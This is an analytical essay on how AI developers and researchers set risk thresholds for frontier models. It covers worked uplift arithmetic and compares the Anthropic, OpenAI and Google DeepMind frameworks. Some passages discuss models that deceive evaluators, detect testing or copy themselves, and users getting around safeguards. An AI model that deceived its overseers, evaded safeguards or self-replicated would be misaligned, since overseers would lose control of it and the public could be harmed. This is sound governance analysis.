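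How strict a numerical threshold is depends partly on how many scenarios it covers. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. If a developer took its limit for biological attacks and applied it separately to each of five pathogens, it would tolerate five times as much total risk.

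The period a threshold covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and so fall outside that period. The invented developer could avoid this by counting an attack in the year the attackers used the model. A nuclear regulator can count harm within a set distance of a power station, but a company with users everywhere has to count harm anywhere in the world.

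The developer must also decide what counts as causing the harm. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Koessler and colleagues think this test alone would include too much and suggest counting only direct effects, which would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. Raman and colleagues include such job losses under socioeconomic disruption. Both positions are reasonable, but a single company can do little about unemployment across an economy, so a limit on job losses probably belongs in law rather than in company policy.

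After these decisions, the developer might define the harm as "an attack with a biological weapon, anywhere in the world, that kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without our model, counted in the year when the attackers used it." It would need other definitions for other harms. In a survey by the OECD, Oxford researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI, most experts wanted separate risk thresholds for separate kinds of harm. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports their average agreement as 1.22 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

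The survey is useful but limited. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part, in September and October 2024. Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, and the survey uses several definitions from that paper, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

### Risk, capability or compute

Some regulators have also used compute thresholds, which limit the amount of computation used to train a model, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk, capability and compute thresholds for different purposes.

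| Threshold | Main advantage | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training | It is a very rough proxy for risk | A filter to pick out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | A developer can test for it more reliably than it can estimate risk | It leaves out who is using the model, how many of them there are and how well society can defend itself | The main trigger for extra safeguards, or for a pause |
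| Risk | It concerns the harm itself | Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable | A basis for setting capability thresholds, and one consideration among several in big decisions |

In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds. A limit on harm keeps a company from wasting a lot of effort on a capability that turns out to be harmless. A company that expresses its cyber risk and its biological risk in expected deaths can also see which needs more safety spending, though they concede that this requires only risk estimates, not a threshold. And a company that fixes its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, just before a launch, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

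However, a company that cannot change its threshold has more reason to skew its risk estimate. With so little data, an analyst could usually find a defensible way to lower the estimate slightly. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outsiders and asking different assessors to judge different steps of an attack, so that nobody sees how their answer affects the total. The experts in the survey agreed strongly that companies might downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking (1.23).

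The main objection to risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. Besides the measurement problems that NIST lists, there have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people want to carry out an attack and how competent they are.

Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to make most of their decisions using capability thresholds, but to set those capability thresholds with the help of risk thresholds. There are three steps:

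1. The company defines a risk threshold.
2. It builds a risk model, which is a map of the steps that lead from something the model can do to the harm.
3. It uses the map to find the level of capability at which the risk would cross the threshold, given the safeguards in place.

The company may still override the result if it has good reason to distrust the estimate.

I think a risk estimate that is too unreliable to decide a launch is still worth using to set the capability threshold that does, because setting the threshold without one is worse. Anyone who draws a line at "expert-level help with a pathogen" has accepted whatever risk exists just below that line, whether or not they have estimated it. Writing down an estimate at least lets other people argue with it. The company can also make the estimate months before a launch, when it is under less pressure to reach a convenient answer.

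The survey only moderately supports this advice. The experts agreed that companies should base capability thresholds on threat models, which describe how harm might occur (1.05). They agreed less strongly with using risk thresholds (0.54), and private-sector experts were marginally against it (−0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else). Overall, the experts were neutral on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block deployment (0.00). They had no strong view on whether compute thresholds should exist (0.28), but agreed that compute alone should never determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

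### The lines that Raman and colleagues recommend

Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds now, and advise erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. Their main principles are to leave a margin of safety, test capabilities thoroughly and in combination, compare the model with a suitable baseline, estimate both likelihood and severity, and involve people outside the industry in setting thresholds. The table below paraphrases the threshold they recommend for each of their eight categories and includes every figure they attach to it.

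| Category | The risk is intolerable if the model… | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack | None here; 25 and 10 percentage points in a case study |
| Cyberattacks | can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences improve, or exposes new kinds of target | None |
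| Autonomy | does open-ended work that helps to improve AI models, can copy itself or its weights elsewhere, can help to develop lethal autonomous weapons, or greatly speeds up sensitive research | None |
| Persuasion | helps fraudsters to outdo existing methods of stealing information or identities, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm | None |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety | None here; 60% in a case study |
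| Toxicity | complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations | None |
| Discrimination | is more biased than industry standards allow and produces substantially unequal outcomes | A ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between groups' outcomes usually means little disparity; a bias score could run from 0 to 1; groups under 500 people are "micro" and over 5,000 "large-scale" |
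| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups in poverty | None |

The figures for discrimination are in footnotes. Before the table, Raman and colleagues also sketch what a fuller threshold might look like, with letters in place of numbers. For example, a y% speed-up in AI research brings a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control.

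Raman and colleagues write that they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes" and describe their work as a template. This is too modest for several rows. A model either can copy itself to another computer or cannot, so a developer that adopted that row would have a red line without needing a number. The row on deception is nearly as firm, and they add that they have high confidence that no model should cross it. They also hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk.

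Other rows are too loose to be red lines. Much depends on the word "substantial", which Raman and colleagues define as "something greater than detectable", so two developers could agree on a model's test result and disagree about whether it was substantial. Some rows describe damage that has already happened, such as misinformation causing severe harm. A regulator could use them to order a product off the market, but a developer couldn't use them to decide whether to release it.

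The row on toxic content has the opposite problem, because it would catch almost every model. If one illegal answer is enough, any model that a determined user can trick has crossed the threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models from seven companies. A workable version would need a rate, such as the share of illegal requests that a model answers under a standard set of attacks.

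Raman and colleagues write that self-replication could be a red line, and that a threshold should therefore sit several levels below it to leave a margin. But the threshold in the autonomy row of their table is self-replication itself, so a developer who copied it would have no margin. A better threshold would be an earlier sign, such as a model completing some of the steps needed to copy itself.

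They also say that some thresholds should prompt only stronger risk management, not an immediate halt. That is sensible for job losses or misinformation, but it means a developer could proceed despite an "intolerable" risk. A developer using the table would have to mark which rows require a halt.

### Getting a number from an uplift study

Raman and colleagues give usable figures in their case study on CBRN weapons, which relies on human uplift studies. These studies measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. The researchers divide the participants into two groups and ask both to produce, for example, an operational plan for a fictitious attack. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the model. Experts then grade the plans, which no one carries out, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

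Under their proposal, the risk is intolerable if, at any relevant stage of an attack, the model does any of the following:

- raises the attackers' estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of their plans by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- takes non-experts at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

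If non-experts score 30 and experts score 80, a model that raises non-experts' scores to 55 crosses the threshold. Raman and colleagues chose the halfway point to leave a margin before models reach expert level. They think this margin is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

Some of their other advice would make the test stricter. Evaluators should have a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can currently get around nearly all safeguards. Where the uncertainty is large, a developer can compare the top of the plausible range of uplift, rather than the average, with the threshold. If the range straddles the threshold, the developer should run a larger study.

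The 60% figure comes from another case study, on models that behave differently when they are being tested. A model that cannot tell a test from real use should guess correctly about half the time. Raman and colleagues treat a score of 60% as a sign that the model may be able to hide what it can do, and say that developers should then stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned with human intentions. They have low confidence in the figure, because a model capable enough to hide its abilities could also answer at random.

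### Choosing the baseline

An uplift study already has a baseline, which is people with the internet but no model. Choosing a baseline for a risk threshold is harder. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the increase in risk (marginal risk) where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and total risk where the danger is new, such as AI systems escaping human control. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

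Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers measure marginal risk against very different baselines. Some compare their model with human performance, others with the world at an earlier date, their own previous model or competitors' models, and this choice can determine the result of the assessment.

Suppose the invented developer will tolerate at most 0.002 additional successful attacks a year. Before any AI models existed, each of the ten yearly attempts had a 0.1% chance of success. With the new model, each would have a 0.2% chance, which adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, five times the limit. But suppose rival models on the market have already raised the chance to 0.18%. Compared with that, the new model adds only 0.002 a year and just meets the limit, so the developer could honestly report either 0.01 or 0.002, depending on the baseline it used.

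Ziosi and colleagues use the phrase "boiling frog" for the gradual rise in total risk when developers keep measuring new models against the latest ones. They point out that European transport regulators also judge a new system against existing ones, under a principle that it should be at least as good overall. This method seems safer for railways, because a new line that is as safe as the old ones leaves the standard where it was, whereas an AI model that is slightly more dangerous than the last one lowers the standard for the next.

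Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to justify each release of an open-weight model by comparing it with the one before. Koessler and colleagues have a related worry that if companies could include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others were going to.

A fixed baseline, such as the world before AI could give this kind of help, stops the drift, but it sometimes means withholding a model for little gain in safety. I would still use it for severe harms. The argument that withholding a model makes no difference depends on evidence that attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it is weaker when that help comes from a rival's model that its owner could still withdraw or make safer. A developer that relies on this argument should publish the figures for both baselines.

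### Choosing the number

Regulators in other industries have set limits on the risk of death for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected several:

- In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.
- In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.
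- For accidents that kill 1,000 people, UK limits on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations are 100,000 times stricter.

These numbers are less transferable than they look. The aviation figure is a rate per hour of flying, so it allows more accidents as people fly more. An AI developer that set a limit per conversation would likewise allow more harm as more people used its product. The limits for large accidents also show that regulators can disagree enormously about the same number of deaths, even with good data and careful thought.

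Even so, they are a useful check. The invented developer's limit of 0.002 a year is 20 times the level that the UK treats as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. The developer could reply that its model operates worldwide and has much greater benefits than a fleet of chemical tankers. That may be true, but the developer would have to show it. If it adopted the UK's level of 1 in 10,000 a year instead, its safeguards would have to remove 99% of the extra risk that the model creates.

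Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to set an acceptable level of risk. Regulators can look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. They can copy another industry, which is what most seem to have done. Or they can weigh costs against benefits, which few have done systematically. Maritime regulators are an exception. They used airlines' revenues to calculate how much benefit aviation produces for each death, then applied that ratio to shipping. This would probably not work well for AI, since a company's revenue may not reflect much of the value of a scientific discovery.

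The surveyed experts gave about equal, mild support to basing thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and no support to basing them on the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02). They agreed that limits from other industries might not suit AI (0.82). They mildly favoured numerical thresholds (0.62), but 32% neither agreed nor disagreed.

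Numbers copied from other sources can also be wrong. In a note on emergency injectors, Raman and colleagues equate 99.99% reliability with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. The correct figure is 1 in 10,000, so a developer that copied theirs would be off by a factor of ten.

Many industries use two lines instead of one. Above the upper line, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Between the lines, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle comes from the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974. Critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation, but with only a single line, a company just below it has no reason to improve. The developer might put its upper line at 0.002 and its lower line at 0.00002, copying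 the hundredfold gap in the UK nuclear rules.

The experts supported a line for unacceptable risk (1.25), another for broadly acceptable risk (0.91) and a duty to keep reducing risk in between (0.90). Yet when asked whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold, they gave an average score of 0.02. They may have wanted more than two tiers, or different numbers for different harms, but the mismatch is a good reason not to read too much into any single score.

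A developer that sets a limit for each harm should also add up the limits. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and don't state the total. Eight limits of 0.002 catastrophes a year would together allow up to 0.016 a year, or about one every 60 years, from a single developer. The sum only makes sense for harms of similar severity, because nobody has a good way to combine deaths and discrimination in one total.

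### Working out the safeguards and the margin

Once the developer has settled the harm, the baseline and the limit, it can calculate how effective its safeguards must be. The fixed baseline is ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The new model doubles that chance, so without safeguards it adds 10 × 0.1% = 0.01 successful attacks a year. The limit is 0.002 added attacks a year, so the safeguards must prevent 0.008 of the 0.01, or 80%.

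The developer then adds a margin. With a twofold margin, it aims for half the limit, or 0.001, and the safeguards must remove 90%.

But the figure of ten attempts a year was a guess, and honest analysts might say the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 30.

| Attempts a year | Attacks added a year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must remove | Share with a twofold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
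| 3 | 0.003 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 80% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 93% | 97% |

A safeguard that blocked half of the extra risk would be more than adequate in the top row and far too weak in the bottom one. The model and the tolerance are the same in every row, and only the number of people who want to commit mass murder changes. The developer has no good way to find out that number, though an intelligence agency might be able to narrow it down.

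The percentages also make the difference look smaller than it is. Going from 80% to 93% cuts the share of risk that gets through from 20% to about 7%. Safeguard teams should probably work with that remaining share, because it is inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

The twofold margin is too small. If the developer removes 90% of the extra risk and there are actually 30 attempts a year, the model still adds 0.003 attacks a year and exceeds the limit. Since the number of attempts could be three times the best guess, the margin would have to be threefold too. A developer should therefore base its margin on the width of its own uncertainty rather than pick a round number. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out margins altogether.

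Other uncertainties widen the range further. If the baseline chance of success could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.3%, and the model doubles it in every case, then without safeguards the model adds between 0.0009 and 0.09 attacks a year. At the low end it needs no safeguards, and at the high end safeguards must remove 98% of the added risk. Real estimates can be about as wide. Raman and colleagues cite a study estimating that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other researchers disputed even that range.

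The calculation is still useful because it shows which unknowns matter, and so where to spend research money. It also lets the developer make some decisions without relying on the best guess. If the safeguards remove 98% of the extra risk, the model is within the limit across the whole range, so the developer doesn't need to settle the number of attempts. If they remove only 60%, even the best guess is over the limit. For the difficult cases in between, the developer needs to decide in advance which end of the range counts. For an irreversible harm with thousands of victims, I would use the high end.

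Some of the advice from Raman and colleagues would settle the matter sooner. If a threshold ignores safeguards because users can get around them, the model's addition of 0.01 is five times the limit and the developer should not release it. That seems too strict for a model the developer runs on its own servers, where it can monitor users and improve the safeguards, but about right for one with open weights.

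### Turning the risk limit into a test score

The developer can now work backwards from the risk limit to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. They mention dividing a biological attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose that an attacker has a 25% chance of getting through each stage and that the stages are independent. The chance of getting through all five is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, as in the example.

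If the model raises the chance at one stage from 25% to 50%, it doubles the overall chance to 0.2%. Raman and colleagues would call the risk intolerable at this 25-point gain, which is also the gain in the example, where the model exceeded the limit fivefold. To stay within the limit without safeguards, the model could raise the chance at one stage by only about 5 points, or at all five stages by about 1 point each.

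The difference is greater for a model that helps a little at every stage. Suppose it adds 24 points at each one, so that no stage reaches 25. The attacker's overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, and with ten attempts a year we should expect a successful attack about every three and a half years. The model would pass the test at every stage, yet the risk would be more than a hundred times the developer's own limit. Raman and colleagues advise evaluators to consider how capabilities combine, but their numerical test applies to one stage at a time. A developer using it should add a limit on the combined effect.

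The 25-point test is practical because a small study can detect a gain that large. If participants' scores typically vary by about 20 points, researchers would need roughly 10 people in each group to detect a 25-point gain reliably, but about 250 in each to detect a 5-point one. Raman and colleagues also warn against setting a threshold so low that any detectable improvement crosses it, because developers might then stop looking carefully. They give a 10% gain as an example of a detectable but not significant effect, and the 5-point limit is even lower.

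The 5-point limit is no more certain than the estimates behind it. It would be about 17 points with 3 attempts a year and about 2 with 30. Experts' grades for a written plan may also poorly predict whether someone could grow and release a pathogen. If the grades overstate the real gain, a higher limit would be justified. The developer could reasonably choose a limit between 5 and 25 points, provided that it records the number of attempts, the baseline and the stages it assumed, so that it can lower the limit if any of them proves wrong.

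## How AI developers' safety frameworks set their thresholds

The largest AI developers have already set their own thresholds in policies generally called frontier safety frameworks. Each describes a few dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the developer will apply once a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came up with the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

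### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit that the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, each company agreed to:

- publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable "unless mitigated"
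- explain in the framework how it would stay below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows a company to define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed them.

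The words "unless mitigated" make these thresholds different from the NIST framework's passage on ceasing. A company whose model could teach someone to make nerve gas has not broken the promise if its filters reliably stop the model from doing so. A company that crosses the threshold must add safeguards, and it has to stop only if they are inadequate. This makes sense, because a capability nobody can use does little harm. But what counts as unacceptable then depends mostly on how good the safeguards have to be, which the companies did not settle in Seoul.

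The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Such thresholds would have given definite content to the Berkeley profile's "broadly recognized notions" of unacceptable risk. The agreement seems to have had little effect on developers. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI was still calling on leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing the next one.

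METR counted twelve published frameworks in a list that predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Five of the companies that signed in Seoul, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, are missing from the list: IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of them may have published frameworks since.

The frameworks change often, so a comparison needs dates. The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI applied it to its newest model in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. That was its third version in 16 months, so anyone borrowing its wording should check for a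 newer one.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and then use it.

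The threshold for novel weapons concerns experts. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the rare specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic gives most of the detail in footnotes:

- The attackers are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.
- The specialists they would otherwise have to recruit number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide.
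- The weapon could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

A team could largely answer the questions in the framework's passage on ceasing development and deployment by specifying the same details for its own product. Each threshold also resembles what NIST's 2024 draft on misuse called a threat profile.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to use and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For known weapons, it plans to maintain its "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls against the theft of model weights.

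For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats early. It recommends much stricter safeguards for the industry, which even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to defeat reliably. This would probably take security at about the level that RAND, a research organisation, calls SL4. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so only its own plan is a fair guide to what it will do.

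By September 2026, Anthropic's models were between the two thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon but could not replace rare experts.

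Users can easily notice the equivalent safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each type of danger, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the full process of making a dangerous biological agent itself.

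OpenAI does not deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model it rates Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. These safeguards apply while only employees can use the model, a period that a deployment threshold would miss.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. When a model reaches a level, the company strengthens security for the model's weights. Before a general release, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

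The three companies' definitions are similar for amateurs with known weapons, which is some evidence that they agree on which capability matters. None of them gives a number for "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", so these words have the same weakness as "substantial" in the thresholds from Raman and colleagues.

Anthropic's novel weapons threshold uses a 2023 baseline and OpenAI's High level uses a 2021 baseline. Both baselines stay fixed when rivals release more capable models.

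Competitors' behavior can still affect later decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk landscape has changed, and to announce the adjustment. Anthropic allows itself to argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs explicit approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Requiring additional approval for this kind of argument is a good idea that a smaller developer could copy at no cost.

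### Automated AI research

The thresholds for AI research contain the most numbers. Developers worry that AI systems could speed up their own development until dangerous capabilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model or trend meets the threshold if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation and not just more staff or computing power, and this seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

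Anthropic defines doubling the pace of AI progress as making two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which multiplies "effective" computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. These gains compound, so two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. The pace has therefore doubled if a single year multiplies effective computing power by about 81, not 18.

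In July 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold so that progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. This excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it steady, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold would not be met.

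A model reaches OpenAI's High level in this area if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

Anthropic's threshold is therefore twice the normal pace, and the numerical part of OpenAI's Critical level is five times. If research ran three times as fast at both companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold while OpenAI would still be well short of that number. By the arithmetic of Anthropic's example, a fivefold pace would multiply effective computing power by 9⁵, or about 59,000, in a year. The practical difference is smaller, since OpenAI's High level and its test for a superhuman researcher could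 both apply earlier. But a company that copied one number without checking how it was derived would be adopting a very different policy from one that copied the other.

Google DeepMind has separate levels for accelerating AI progress and for automating AI research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the first applies when models substantially accelerate AI progress beyond historical rates. The other applies to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

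Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to apply even a numerical threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

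On 9 November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first judgement is about a single model and the second is about the whole company's progress.

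The policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling. This is sensible because a trend in test results can only confirm an acceleration after the research behind it has finished, but it leaves outsiders less to check. Anthropic didn't tell the regulator which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Under Anthropic's plan, meeting this threshold leads to more oversight but does not require a halt. The company will log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems. It will also run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and get at least one independent expert to review its reports on the results. It also recommends that AI companies adopt monitoring or controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing the company's models.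 Any company whose staff have access to a dangerous model should consider including this in its risk tolerance policy.

### Following cyber attack through the frameworks

Cyberattack capability is a good basis for comparing the frameworks because all three companies test for it and models have improved at it quickly. The table shows the capability that defines each level, the evidence the company relies on, and whether the company states how likely or severe the harm would be.

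| Threshold | Capability that defines it | Evidence | Harm stated | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Tests and expert judgement, with no pass mark | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; no likelihood | Safeguards before deployment |
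| OpenAI, Critical | Finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | Tests and expert judgement, with no pass mark | The same | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early-warning tests that should flag a model before it reaches the level | "Severe", with no figure; no likelihood | Stronger security for weights; a safety case before release |
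| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | None under this policy | None | None under this policy |

OpenAI's severity figures come from its definition of severe harm, which applies to every category. They are the closest that any of the three frameworks comes to stating a severity limit. An organisation following the Berkeley profile would still need to decide how probable such a harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable, and OpenAI gives no figure for that probability.

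Google DeepMind's wording resembles a risk threshold, because taking "expected harm" literally would require a company to estimate both likelihood and severity. But the wording gives no figure for either, so evaluators still have to rely on what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute describes this threshold as qualitative.

OpenAI uses test scores as evidence when judging whether a model could reach its High level of cybersecurity risk. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then started to plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High, but did not announce whether a score of 76% met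 that threshold.

OpenAI went through a similar process at the Critical level with Astra, a model still in development. In August 2026, it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that further evidence had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

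"Cannot rule out" is a useful rule for risk profiles to borrow. Under this rule, a developer applies extra safeguards unless it has ruled out a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer's tests leave a 30% chance that a model has such a capability. The developer would apply the safeguards under this rule, but would release the model without them if it acted only on proof that the capability was present. The stricter rule produces more false alarms, but the resulting delays are less serious than the deaths a missed capability could cause.

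The capability thresholds are difficult to test directly. No company can try its model against many real, well-protected critical systems without breaking into them, so evaluators use practice targets and judge how far the results carry over to real ones. A model that succeeds against three hardened test systems may or may not succeed against "many" real ones. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing, before testing, how many systems, and what kind, a model would have to defeat.

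Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no cyber threshold and concentrates on risks such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic sets out its cyber tiers in a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet a Californian law and which also covers radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control.

In practice, Anthropic's cyber safeguards are strict and unusually easy to measure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. The tiers in the table below are levels of access that Anthropic grants after checking an applicant's identity.

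| Access | Blocked attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access, for teams protecting their own systems | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised attack testing | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The safeguards reduced the model's success rate from 68% to zero for an ordinary user. The invented developer in the previous section needed this kind of figure to know whether its safeguards removed 80% or 98% of the added risk. But even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and an attacker who tried to fool the classifiers might do better than one who simply asked. Anthropic also has no published limit to compare the result with.

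The access tiers are better than a single threshold for everyone. Giving an exploit to a hospital's security team carries a very different risk from giving the same exploit to an anonymous user. By checking applicants and giving them different levels of access, a company accounts for the likelihood of misuse, which a capability threshold leaves out, without having to quantify it.

### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

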